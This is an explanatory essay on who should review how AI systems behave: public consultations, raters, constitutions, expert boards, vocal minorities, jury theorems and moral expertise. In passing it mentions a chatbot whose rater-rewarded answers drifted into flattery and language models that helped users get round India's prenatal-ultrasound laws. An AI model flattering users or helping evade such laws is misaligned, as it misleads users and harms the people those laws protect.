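# Public, Expert and Multi-Stakeholder Review of AI Systems, and the Problem of Vocal Minorities

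## Who reviews AI systems, and what counts as a vocal minority

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and governments that regulate it, often ask outsiders to judge how AI systems should behave. Some are specialists in law, security or ethics. Others are members of the public, who answer surveys, comment on draft policies, rate a chatbot's answers or sit on panels. Advocates hope that outside review will catch harms that developers miss and make the rules more legitimate. Sceptics doubt that lay people know enough, or that those who take part are representative of the population. The second doubt concerns vocal minorities, which are small groups whose share of the input is much larger than their share of the population.

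The exercises differ greatly in size and purpose. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave (*Collective alignment*, 2025). Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, invited its users to talk to an AI interviewer during one week in December 2025 and heard from people in 159 countries (*What 81,000 people want from AI*). Outside the companies, Mushkani's *Voices in the Loop* (2026) catalogued 131 projects that gave affected people or frontline workers a documented way to influence an AI system. Participants mostly helped to frame the problem, evaluate the system or oversee it, and less often helped to develop or train the model. The projects cluster in a few countries, but Mushkani searched mainly in English and German and may have missed others.

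### What the reviewers judge

"Reviewing AI" can mean judging the principles behind a model, its outputs, a system in use, or public policy.

OpenAI sets out its principles in the Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave. It contains hard rules that users cannot override and defaults that they can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the Spec, the model should write the plan without first lecturing the user on the ethics of tobacco. A reviewer of principles asks whether that is the right rule.

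Someone who reviews outputs checks whether a model's answers follow the rules, are true, or insult anyone. This work includes red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A model's outputs can conflict with its developer's principles. OpenAI acknowledges that training may lag behind changes to its Model Spec or teach behaviour that conflicts with it. A survey that finds wide agreement with a company's principles is therefore no evidence that its models follow them.

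A deployed system includes more than a model. ChatGPT also has memory, monitoring and policy enforcement, none of which the Model Spec fully describes. A city's system includes an office that acts on its results and perhaps an appeals procedure. Mushkani points to Helsinki and Amsterdam, which publish registers of the algorithms they use and take feedback on them. Reviewers at this stage can ask whether the city should use the system at all.

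Public policy covers laws and strategies that apply to many AI systems at once. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three government consultations on such policies. Australia asked about responsible AI in general, Colombia about a national plan for adopting AI, and the United States about models whose parameters anyone can download.

### Six forms of review

The table sorts the common forms of review by who takes part, what they do and what authority they have. The political scientist Archon Fung uses three similar criteria to classify public participation in general.

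| Form | Who chooses the participants | What they do | Whether the result binds anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert board | The organiser appoints them for their knowledge or standing | Examine evidence or cases and give a judgment | Usually not, unless a charter gives the board power over certain cases |
| Open call | Participants choose themselves | Comment on a draft or fill in a form | No |
| Crowdsourced rating or testing | A company hires raters, or volunteers sign up | Compare responses, or try to make a system fail | No, but ratings can go straight into training |
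| Representative survey | The organiser recruits a sample that matches a population on traits such as age, sex and region | Answer set questions, usually without preparation | No |
| Citizens' panel | A lottery, usually with quotas | Study a question, hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations | Rarely; only if an authority commits itself beforehand |
| Multi-stakeholder body | The organiser invites companies, civil society, academics and officials, who may send delegates | Negotiate rules or advice | Depends on the agreement that set it up |

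Organisers often combine these forms. The Australian government received 510 written submissions, held roundtables and a town hall with 345 participants, and afterwards set up a temporary expert group.

The last column leaves out some gradations. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) ranks decisions from 0 to 5 by how much power an authority has handed over. At level 0 the authority decides alone. At level 1 a public process advises the authority, which can use the advice as it likes. At level 2 the process produces a finished rule, which takes effect unless the authority vetoes or amends it through a preset procedure. Level 3 removes the veto. At level 4 the authority also gives up control over when a process starts, because set conditions trigger it. At level 5 the public system decides how and when to use such processes at all.

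Most of the well-known company exercises sit at level 1. Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Community Forums there, along with Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and evaluated principles for a model. Meta's Oversight Board, an appointed body, reaches level 4 when it rules on individual posts on the company's platforms, but only level 1 when it advises on general policy. Of these groups, only the Oversight Board can do more than advise, and unlike the others it was never meant to represent the public. The pattern seems to hold more widely. According to *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), governance frameworks for AI rarely include a concrete mechanism that ties a community's input to a change in the system.

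### How raters and constitutions shape a model

Paid raters have no formal authority, but their judgments may change a model more directly than a panel's report does. A rater sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which responses raters will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher on the reward model.

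A constitution, in this setting, is a written set of principles for training a model. The model criticises and revises its own responses using those principles (Fortune, 2026), then learns from the revisions. It also ranks possible responses by the same principles, and these rankings replace much of the human comparison that would otherwise be needed. One reason Anthropic gave for the approach in 2023 was that human review of even a fraction of a model's outputs takes a great deal of time and money. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution replaced a list of standalone principles with long explanations of the reasons behind them. The company consulted outside experts on the text.

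Small groups can gain influence in different ways under the two methods. When raters train the model, a person's influence grows with the number of comparisons they make, so someone who judges 1,000 pairs counts ten times as much as someone who judges 100, unless the developers correct for it. Under a constitution, the number of comments matters less than the choice of words, because a single sentence can affect every response it applies to, which gives power to whoever decides which sentences to include.

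### Vocal minorities, minority groups and organised interests

A vocal minority is a small number of people who provide much of the input. This differs from a minority group, which is a small part of a population that shares an identity, a circumstance or an opinion, and which often provides little input. Blind users of a chatbot, for example, are a minority group regardless of how much feedback they send. If they send most of the feedback on a new design, they are also a vocal minority.

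An organised interest is a firm, trade association, union or campaign with a stake in the outcome and usually the staff to pursue it. Aaronson and Moreno quote a warning from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that governments should not let such "vocal vested interests" dominate consultations. Of the 447 submissions that Australia published, 161 came from individuals, 106 from firms and 30 from business or trade associations. Those counts are a poor guide to influence, because an association may speak for hundreds of companies in one document, and a well-researched submission from a single firm may sway officials more than 50 short notes from citizens.

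The weight ratio, a group's share of the input divided by its share of the relevant population, makes the idea of a vocal minority measurable. If 2% of the population supplies 50% of the comments, its ratio is 50 ÷ 2 = 25. The other 98% supply the remaining half, so their ratio is about 0.51. The average member of the small group therefore has 49 times the weight of the average member of the rest.

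How far this distorts the result depends on how much the small group's views differ from everyone else's. Suppose that everyone in the 2% favours a strict rule and that 30% of the others do. True support is then about 31%. If the comments from outside the group fairly reflect opinion there, 65% of all comments will favour the rule, and an official who counts them will wrongly conclude that a solid majority supports it. In general, the error equals (s − p) × (a − b), where s is the group's share of the input, p is its share of the population, and a and b are the levels of support inside and outside it. The error is zero when a equals b, however active the group is.

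In practice, p is hard to find. Comments show how much a group has contributed, but its share of the population has to come from a census or a separate survey. Aaronson and Moreno report that 81 of the 326 comments in the American consultation came from anonymous individuals, who strongly favoured open-source AI. Whether people with that view were over-represented depends on how many Americans share it, which cannot be determined from the comments. Defining the group as "the people who commented" does not help, because a tiny minority would then account for all the comments in every open call.

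Even at a ratio of 1, a survey may not capture a small group's views reliably. In a representative survey of 1,000 people, a group that forms 2% of the population contributes about 20 answers, with a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 22 percentage points. Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia (2023), in *What do the public think about AI?*, an evidence review for the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, found this limitation in one of the institute's own surveys, which had too few Black and Asian respondents to represent their views well. They want separate research with the people whom AI affects most and whom surveys represent least.

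### Which population counts

Every weight ratio depends on the population chosen for comparison. Take a hypothetical system that screens claims for disability benefits. Disabled claimants make up 2% of all citizens and send half of the comments on the system, so measured against all citizens their ratio is 25, and they look like a vocal minority. But they might be 40% of the people whose claims the system screens. Measured against that population, their ratio is 1.25, which is close to proportionate.

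Existing exercises have consulted different populations. Anthropic's interviews drew on users of Claude, which leaves out anyone who does not use it, including people whose job applications or essays someone else runs through it. The participants also chose themselves, so they may not represent Claude's users as a whole. Collective Constitutional AI took the American public as its population. The political theorist Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity as a whole. The Ada Lovelace Institute holds that no decision about AI is legitimate without the views of those it affects most.

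Colombia's consultation shows how much the choice of comparison group matters. Academics sent 42 of its 73 responses, or 57.5%. If they made up as much as 2% of Colombian adults, which is surely an overestimate, their weight ratio would be about 29. Compared with Colombians who already work on AI policy, the same share might be unremarkable. The right comparison depends on whom the policy is for, which can't be determined statistically, and people who disagree about that will keep disagreeing about whether a given group is overrepresented.

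### Three standards for a better assessment

"Does public review improve the ethical assessment of AI?" is also less clear than it looks, because "improve" can refer to three different achievements.

One standard is whether the review finds more real problems. Suppose 200 people with speech impairments report that a voice assistant cuts them off in mid-sentence. Engineers can check the complaint, and whether it is true doesn't depend on how many people made it. By this standard, a high weight ratio is harmless and may even help, since persistent people find more faults. However, reviewers who all search in the same place will miss faults elsewhere.

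Another standard is matching considered values, meaning the views people hold once they have learned the relevant facts and heard from those who disagree. By this standard, how much weight each person has in the result matters a good deal. If the same 200 people supply most of the votes on how long the assistant should wait before it replies to anyone, the result may not be what users at large would choose on reflection. A survey does not settle this because it captures immediate attitudes, as Field Reid and colleagues point out, whereas deliberation gives people time to learn and reason. However, nobody has an independent measure of considered values, and researchers who use a citizens' panel as the measure cannot then treat a match with it as evidence that citizens' panels work.

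The remaining standard is whether people accept the process as fair, especially those who dislike the outcome. Researchers can measure this by asking them, and the starting point is low. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that only 32% of citizens in its member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. However, acceptance does not prove that a process has merit, because people may be content with a consultation that changed nothing. This is why critics speak of "participation washing".

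A review process can do well by one standard and badly by another. Ten skilled testers may find more dangerous faults than 1,000 randomly chosen citizens and still have no claim to decide how a model should discuss abortion. Ovadya and colleagues list the usual justifications for democracy as including better knowledge, greater legitimacy and moral equality, the idea that people are owed an equal share of power. Moral equality is an argument for public review that doesn't depend on results, so someone who holds that view could accept that experts find more faults and still object to leaving the decision to them.

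## The case for giving the general public a say

People who want the public involved in AI usually start by describing who makes the decisions now. In *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, the post announcing its first public consultations, the American nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project describes the usual arrangement, in which technologists build, investors choose what gets built, regulators steer development away from risks, and everyone assumes that the collective good will follow. The group thinks this arrangement fails when a technology affects a whole society at once, because a few firms under market pressure cannot decide what the public wants from AI, and policy is slow and imprecise.

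Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, objects that small groups inside companies write the rules for AI behaviour behind closed doors. Siu helps to run Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which organises discussions among representative groups of citizens. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, adds that the executives and officials who make these choices face no political accountability. Austin cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction. Those answers show a wish for restraint, but they don't show that people want to write the rules themselves, since many respondents may want Congress to do it.

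Supporters of public involvement make three arguments, which can succeed or fail separately. The legitimacy argument is that people who live under rules should help to set them. The knowledge argument is that users run into harms that developers did not foresee. The statistical argument is that when many people judge independently, their errors cancel out.

### Legitimacy and fair process

The legitimacy argument, like the appeal to moral equality, does not depend on results. In *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, Daly (2026) applies it to teachers who must decide whether an AI tool belongs in the classroom and to residents near a proposed data centre.

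For many products, a company can reasonably argue that it may write its own rules because anyone who dislikes them can use another product. That argument is weaker when an employer or a public agency chooses the system for other people, or when much of the population gets answers from the same few models. Advocates mostly accept that not every decision needs public input. Ovadya and colleagues think democratic processes are particularly valuable for decisions with systemic effects on society, which would include how a popular chatbot discusses elections but probably not the tone of a recipe app.

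The most careful version of the argument comes from Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, asks which moral principles developers should build into AI. He argues that they should look for a fair way to choose principles, given that people disagree, rather than for the true moral theory. No theory now available is likely to capture the whole truth about morality, because each of the main Western candidates either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some cases or leaves too much open. Even if someone found the true theory, they could not convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning alone, since reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live (the political philosopher John Rawls called this "the fact of reasonable pluralism"). Building AI on that theory would then impose it on people who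 reject it, and with a powerful technology that could amount to domination.

Gabriel considers three ways developers could choose principles for AI systems. They could look for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people accept for different reasons, as a religious believer and a secular lawyer might both accept a right not to be tortured. They could ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Or they could combine people's actual views through voting and discussion.

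Only the last of these requires consulting the public. A philosopher can work through the veil of ignorance alone, and a researcher can look for consensus in existing documents. But Gabriel gives a reason to distrust those documents. A 2019 review of 84 codes of AI ethics found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and privacy, but private companies had written the largest share, and Africa and South America were among the regions with little representation. The codes also disagreed about what the principles meant. For Gabriel, another advantage of voting and discussion is that they can show that people have actually endorsed a principle, while the other methods show at most that it is justified. Gabriel thinks endorsement may matter little for weak systems but could be necessary for those that make national or international decisions.

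Gabriel acknowledges a gap in the proposal. Before people can vote on principles, somebody has to decide who votes, where and by what method, and those choices need a fair process too. Gabriel follows the economist Amartya Sen in answering that no perfect procedure exists and that designing a good enough one is an art.

Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, is willing to begin with a quite imperfect public consultation. She wants AI companies to use their chatbots, some of which reach around a billion people a month, to ask users worldwide what AI should do and what it should never do. Slower online discussions and citizens' assemblies would then correct the resulting draft. Landemore concedes that input from a "possibly unrepresentative fraction of humanity" would have only limited legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions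 without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the documents. The comparison is fair up to a point, but those constitutions set up legislatures and elections through which excluded groups could eventually seek change. A company's consultation creates no such channels unless someone adds them.

### Harms that developers do not foresee

One argument for consulting the public rests on what people know rather than on their rights. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024) holds that developers cannot fully anticipate many important harms before they release a model, so they have to learn about them from the people who use it. The same organization's *Global Dialogues* says that leaving all the decisions to a small group of similar people is likely to produce blind spots and monoculture. Siu adds that competition makes this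 worse, because a team in a hurry has little time to look for problems that its own members never encounter.

Siddarth (2025), who founded the Collective Intelligence Project, reports in *AI + Democracy* that language models have been circumventing India's laws restricting prenatal ultrasound. India has these laws because some parents have used ultrasound to learn the sex of a fetus and abort girls. A safety team in California could easily miss this. It is less clear that the case calls for consulting the general public, since an Indian doctor or health lawyer would probably have spotted the problem sooner than a randomly chosen citizen. The developers lacked local knowledge, and lay people are one of several sources of it.

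This argument also requires less than the argument from legitimacy. If one user reports a real fault, the developer can confirm and fix it whether or not that user is typical. A good complaints system might therefore supply most of the knowledge without a survey, a panel or a vote. Landemore makes the stronger claim that public input can improve a model as a whole, and cites Collective Constitutional AI, whose model gave less biased answers than the standard one in some areas.

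### The Condorcet jury theorem

A crowd can be accurate even when its members are not. At a cattle fair in 1906 the statistician Francis Galton studied written guesses at the slaughtered weight of an ox, and the middle guess came within 0.8% of the true figure. The guesses that were too high and those that were too low largely cancelled out.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, had proved a similar result for votes in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its conditions. A group chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Each person has the same probability of choosing correctly, and it is greater than one half. The votes are independent, so knowing whether one person is right doesn't help predict whether another is. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right increases as the group grows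 (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and that probability approaches 1.

Suppose three people vote, and each is independently right with probability p = 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, which is higher than any one member's 0.6. For a group of n people, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k larger than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k people are right.

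The table applies this to larger groups, first under Condorcet's conditions and then with one of them broken.

| How people vote | One person is right | A majority of 11 is right | A majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, p = 0.6 | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| Independently, p = 0.4 | 40% | 25% | 2% |
| All rely on shared evidence that misleads on a quarter of questions | 60% | 71% | 75% |
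| Each copies the same commentator half the time | 60% | 62% | 60% |

As the second row shows, if people are more often wrong than right, a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong answer, so the theorem supports public review only on questions where ordinary people are right more than half the time. Accuracy also rises slowly with group size when people are only slightly better than chance. At p = 0.51, a majority vote of 101 people is right about 58% of the time, and reaching 98% takes roughly 10,000 people.

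In the third row, everyone follows the same news coverage. It is sound on three-quarters of questions, where each person is right with probability 0.7, and misleading on the rest, where that probability falls to 0.3. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall, but people now tend to be wrong on the same questions. A big crowd therefore gets nearly all the questions right where the coverage is sound and nearly all the others wrong, so even a million voters could not do better than 75%. A secret ballot does not help, because this happens even when nobody influences anyone else.

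The example also illustrates Dietrich's (2008) argument that Condorcet's two conditions, competence and independence, are never justified at the same time. Over all the questions, people in the example are competent, since they are right 60% of the time, but their errors are correlated. Within the misleading questions alone, their votes are independent, but they are no longer competent. Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann later weakened the competence condition so that people need only do well more often than badly. Under this more modest but far more believable theorem, larger groups are still better than smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off at a limit set by the quality of the evidence.

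The last row adds an opinion leader, a well-known commentator who is right 60% of the time. Each voter copies the commentator with probability 0.5 and otherwise decides alone. If the commentator is wrong, each voter is right with a probability of only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the majority is almost always wrong too. The 101 voters together are therefore no more reliable than the commentator. For the majority of a very large crowd to be right even when the commentator is wrong, each person would have to copy less than one time in six.

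Coordination does similar damage. Suppose 20 of the 101 voters agree in advance to vote the same way, while the other 81 decide independently. If the shared choice is as likely to be right as any one voter's, the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to about 73%, because the 20 votes now reflect a single judgment. If the 20 have settled on the wrong answer, it falls to about a third. Members of an organised campaign have normally chosen their side before the vote opens, so they add votes without adding information.

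The theorem also does not favour lay people over specialists. If people err independently, three who are each right 90% of the time produce a correct majority about 97% of the time, roughly as often as 101 who are each right 60% of the time. One democratic reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the philosopher David Estlund, is that nobody can identify the more competent people beyond reasonable doubt, and that those left out could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. That may well be correct, but it is an argument about legitimacy and does not depend on crowds being accurate.

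### Whether ethical questions have right answers

All these calculations assume that one option is correct before anyone votes. That assumption is reasonable when the question is whether a chatbot gave false medical information, but much less obviously so when it is whether the chatbot should write jokes about religion.

Some critics think this rules out jury theorems in ethics altogether, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that the standard of correctness only has to exist independently of the vote. It could be a timeless moral fact or a norm that a society constructed before the group began its work. The entry suggests that a badly defined question is the more common problem in political decisions. If 1,000 people are asked whether a chatbot should refuse to discuss self-harm, some will answer for themselves while others think of a vulnerable teenager. The majority vote is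 then hard to interpret because people were answering different questions.

One solution is to ask people only which rule would be best for them. Under suitable assumptions, a majority vote in a large group then reliably finds the rule that benefits most people. But every vote counts equally, however much the voter stands to lose, so a rule that saves 60 people a little time would win even if it seriously harmed 40 others.

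The appeal to accuracy is consistent with Gabriel's argument, because a moral question could have a correct answer that nobody can prove to those who disagree. But the two arguments support different kinds of authority for a majority. If people should accept its verdict because it is probably true, a dissenter with better evidence has good grounds to reject it, whereas if they should accept it because the process was fair, the dissenter has reason to go along even when the majority is mistaken. Advocates who use both arguments seldom say which they would keep when a dissenter has better evidence.

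### When popular views are wrong

The usual objection to public review is that the public may be wrong or prejudiced. Many people hold racist or sexist views, and AI systems should not copy those views. Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)* raises this objection itself. Its authors created the Moral Machine, a website that has collected forty million answers to dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. They say they do not believe that "what is popular is always right", and they do not want engineers to code the answers into cars.

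The researchers make a modest case for consulting the public. Experts may be better placed to make the decision, but they still have to find out what the public thinks, and the existing methods have faults. Polls are costly and seldom reveal people's reasons, while calls for comment mainly reach those who already follow the subject. Crowdsourced judgments could fill some of the gap and help officials choose between conflicting recommendations. A German commission on automated driving, for example, recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries, but also prohibited offsetting one victim against another. Officials might reasonably consider which of the two the public finds more acceptable. When experts overrule the public, as the commission did by rejecting the common preference for sparing the young over the old, they at least know what they will have to explain. The researchers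 also admit that their participants were self-selected and that their scenarios were much simpler than real accidents.

This reply has a weak step. The authors ask how experts can know what is in the public's interest, but then offer a way to measure what the public prefers. Gabriel explains that the two can differ because people sometimes want things that harm them, or want to harm others, and people who have had little all their lives may have learned to want little. For that reason, Gabriel denies that developers can make AI ethical just by training it on people's existing choices. Earlier societies accepted serious injustices as normal, and ours may be doing so too, so any process for choosing principles should be able to cope with widespread moral error. Gabriel concludes that it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present-day morality.

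Siu relies on better-informed opinion instead. Participants in the Stanford lab's forums read briefing materials, talk in small groups and question experts before they give their views. Siu has organised hundreds of these forums and is certain that they leave people better informed and better able to weigh trade-offs. But this is an organiser's testimony about the method in general, and a well-informed group can still be unjust. Discussion also makes people's sources more alike, so their votes become less independent even as each person learns more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the gain in competence will usually matter more, but notes that groups sometimes spread misleading evidence or follow bad leaders.

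Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* presents public input as a way to direct experts to the issues that matter most to people, not as a replacement for expertise. Its author worked with the Stanford lab while at Meta.

These modest versions are easy to defend because they leave the final decision with someone else. They satisfy the argument from knowledge, which only requires decision-makers to listen, but not the argument from legitimacy, because people whose advice officials may ignore have not helped to set the rules they live under. Some advocates accept this and ask for more. Siu calls voluntary experiments by companies insufficient, and the Collective Intelligence Project wants institutions that can "compel action based on the public interest". Giving such institutions more power makes it more important that the public is right.

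## The case for leaving the judgment to experts

Some people who want to hear from the public would still leave the final judgment to specialists. On this view, an expert board uses surveys and consultations to learn what people want and fear, then decides, publishes its reasons and answers for its mistakes.

Even supporters of wider participation see the difficulty that leads others to favor leaving the judgment to experts. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) calls for inclusive governance because AI now affects health care, employment and justice, but also points to a large gap in knowledge between experts and the public, and asks how lay people can contribute to decisions that require deep technical understanding.

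The public seems fairly willing to leave these decisions to experts. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and asked whom they trust to make decisions about AI's development and use. Independent experts were trusted by 43%, compared with 20% for the federal government and 15% for AI companies. The experts' independence matters because many of the people who know most about the newest models work for AI companies, which few respondents trust.

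### Harms that one person cannot see

A user can recognise an insult, and often a wrong answer, but other harms show up only across many cases. An applicant rejected by a hiring system sees one rejection, while a statistician with 50,000 applications can check whether the system rejects women more often than equally qualified men.

Slow harms are hard to notice for a different reason. In Anthropic's survey, 56% of Americans worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves. About a fifth of this group expected significant disruption if AI became unavailable the next day, compared with about a third of those who were not worried. This weakly suggests that people's worry is a poor guide to their own exposure, though a person can miss a useful tool without having lost the ability to think. In Anthropic's separate interviews with Claude users, educators were 2.5 to 3 times more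 likely than average to report having seen such a decline first-hand, presumably in their students. Teachers watch many students over months or years, which gives them evidence that typical users and typical AI researchers lack.

People also tend to worry about familiar harms. Anthropic notes that the most common fears, such as job loss, misinformation and surveillance, all have precedents in older technologies, and that Americans mentioned criminal use more often than AI "going rogue". These priorities may be right, and experts disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control. But people who judge by precedent will be slow to notice a new kind of danger.

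Scale causes a further problem for anyone who judges one response at a time. Suppose a million people a month ask a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. Nearly all are parents, carers or nurses, but 500 are thinking of harming themselves. A rater who read 1,000 of these conversations would have only about a 39% chance of meeting even one of the 500, and might not recognise it. To the rater, a plain answer looks helpful almost every time. Whoever writes the rule has to think about all million conversations at once. (Approval of single answers can also reward flattery, as OpenAI discovered with its GPT-4o model in 2025.)

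Finally, a board can explain its decisions. A survey may show that 58% of respondents prefer a rule, but nobody can question those respondents about their reasons. When a board publishes its reasoning, critics can challenge it and compare it with the previous year's. This makes the board accountable only if someone outside it can demand the reasons or replace the members. A board that a company appoints and can dissolve answers mainly to that company.

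### Where technical knowledge runs out

Toxicologists and psychiatrists could estimate how many of the 500 a refusal would protect and how many frightened parents it would leave without help. But they would have no scientific method for weighing one number against the other.

General values rarely decide particular cases, which limits Tech Policy Press's proposal to split the work and let the public define the values. Most people value both protecting vulnerable users and keeping medical information freely available, and the painkiller question arises because the two conflict. Somebody has to make a moral judgment about how much each should count, and a medical degree doesn't obviously qualify someone to make it. Expert review of ethics therefore depends on a further claim, that some people are better than others at moral judgment.

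### Singer, Archard and moral expertise

In the mid-twentieth century, several leading British philosophers denied that their subject could guide anyone's conduct. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgments express attitudes and so cannot be true or false. C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have "no special information not available to the general public" about right and wrong, and compared ethical theory to the mathematics of a golf ball's flight, which does not help anyone play golf.

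Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on animals and global poverty, attacked this view in a 1972 article called "Moral Experts". In *Writings on an Ethical Life*, he says that reaching a sound moral conclusion requires gathering the facts, deciding which are relevant, combining them with a basic moral position and guarding against bias, such as the way a wish to eat meat might distort his own thinking about animals. Someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time, can reasonably expect to get this right more often than someone who lacks both. Because this is a claim about likelihood, it can be true even though philosophers make mistakes. But it supports relying on experts less than it first appears to, since organisers can also give lay people time, as they do in citizens' panels.

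Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, argues against deferring to moral philosophers, but he rejects the usual reasons for doubting their expertise. These are that philosophers disagree too much, that nobody can identify the moral experts, that morality is not objective enough for expertise, and that ordinary people ignore experts' moral advice. Disagreement and ignored advice would count against economists and doctors too. His own objection is that modern moral philosophers base their theories on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and live by. On his account, a moral theorist therefore has to care what people believe about cruelty and broken promises, whereas a chemist can ignore what the public believes about acids. He allows that philosophers may have a limited expertise, because they alone can develop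 these beliefs into a complete set of judgments, but he thinks the values of autonomy and democracy give them reason not to want other people's deference.

Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, explains that much of his work consists of showing that common beliefs conflict. Most people think it seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet see nothing wrong in failing to spend a similar sum to save a child in a poor country. Singer thinks these beliefs are inconsistent, but he acknowledges that people could restore consistency by giving up either one.

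The same happens with rules for AI. Someone may think that a chatbot should never help to deceive anybody, and also that it should help to plan a surprise party. A philosopher can point out the conflict and suggest exceptions that would remove it, but choosing among them takes a further judgment. *How moral philosophers can help society* (Mintz-Woo, 2025) takes a similar view, that philosophers should help people make better-informed choices while leaving room for disagreement about how much each theoretical advantage and drawback should count. This is a good argument for having philosophers advise whoever decides, but supporters of expert review want the experts to decide and others to advise.

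Philosophers mostly agree with Singer, but they have a stake in the question. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a study of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe moral expertise exists and think philosophical training helps people acquire it, though they disagree about what it consists of.

### Whether philosophers resist order effects

Experiments can test one part of the dispute by looking for order effects, which occur when people judge a case differently depending on which case they saw before it. Order is morally irrelevant, so a skilled moral judge should be able to resist its influence.

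In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented hypothetical cases in varying order to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Schwitzgebel's early account of the work, *Instability of philosophers' judgments* (2011), describes these groups as academics from other fields and people outside universities. The order affected all three groups' judgments by a similar amount. It also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. Depending on the order, 62% or 46% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine.

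In a second experiment, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tried to test expertise under the most favourable conditions. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 professors who specialised in ethics, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each read two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless somebody acts. In the Switch case, the person diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. In the other case, the person either pushes a hiker into its path (Push) or pulls a lever that drops someone there (Drop). Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). A randomly chosen half were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to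 wait 15 seconds before answering.

Across all participants, the average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The share who gave Push and Switch the same rating rose from 24% when Switch came first to 45% when it came second. Philosophers shifted about as much as everyone else. Instructions to reflect roughly doubled the time people took but did not shrink the order effect. The share who gave both of their cases the same rating rose from 26% to 56% among ethics specialists and from 42% to 52% among other philosophers. The specialists' larger shift may be chance, since it rests on about 100 people, but there is no sign that specialising in ethics protected them from the effect.

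The researchers also tested whether wording affected people's choices. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless officials act. They can save 200 for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. In scenarios of this kind, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, but only 32% did when they were described in terms of lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. Later studies have confirmed that the order in which cases are presented affects philosophers' judgments, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021).

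These results greatly weaken the idea that a philosopher's immediate reaction to a case deserves extra weight. They weaken Singer's argument less, because it concerns people with ample time to collect facts and examine arguments. Participants in the reflection group typically spent about a minute and a half, alone, on their first trolley case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite earlier research in which philosophy graduate students were much better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments. In the 2015 experiment, the order of the cases no longer made a detectable difference to philosophers' support for double effect, which was 59% in one order and 62% in the other.

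An expert board should therefore ask its members for arguments, which other people can check, and treat their gut reactions like anybody else's. It could also show members the cases in different orders and collect their ratings before they discuss them. The same precautions would make sense for a citizens' panel.

### Experts as a small group with their own outlook

The main objection to expert review is that experts are themselves a tiny and unusual group. If 15 specialists decide how a chatbot should treat a billion users, their weight ratio (their share of the decision divided by their share of the population) is about 67 million, far higher than that of any letter-writing campaign. As with any vocal minority, the damage depends on how far their views differ from everyone else's.

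The public and AI experts differ a great deal on AI's benefits. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, questioned 5,410 adults in August 2024 and surveyed AI experts separately. The table combines Pew's findings with figures from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field.

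| View | AI experts | US public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
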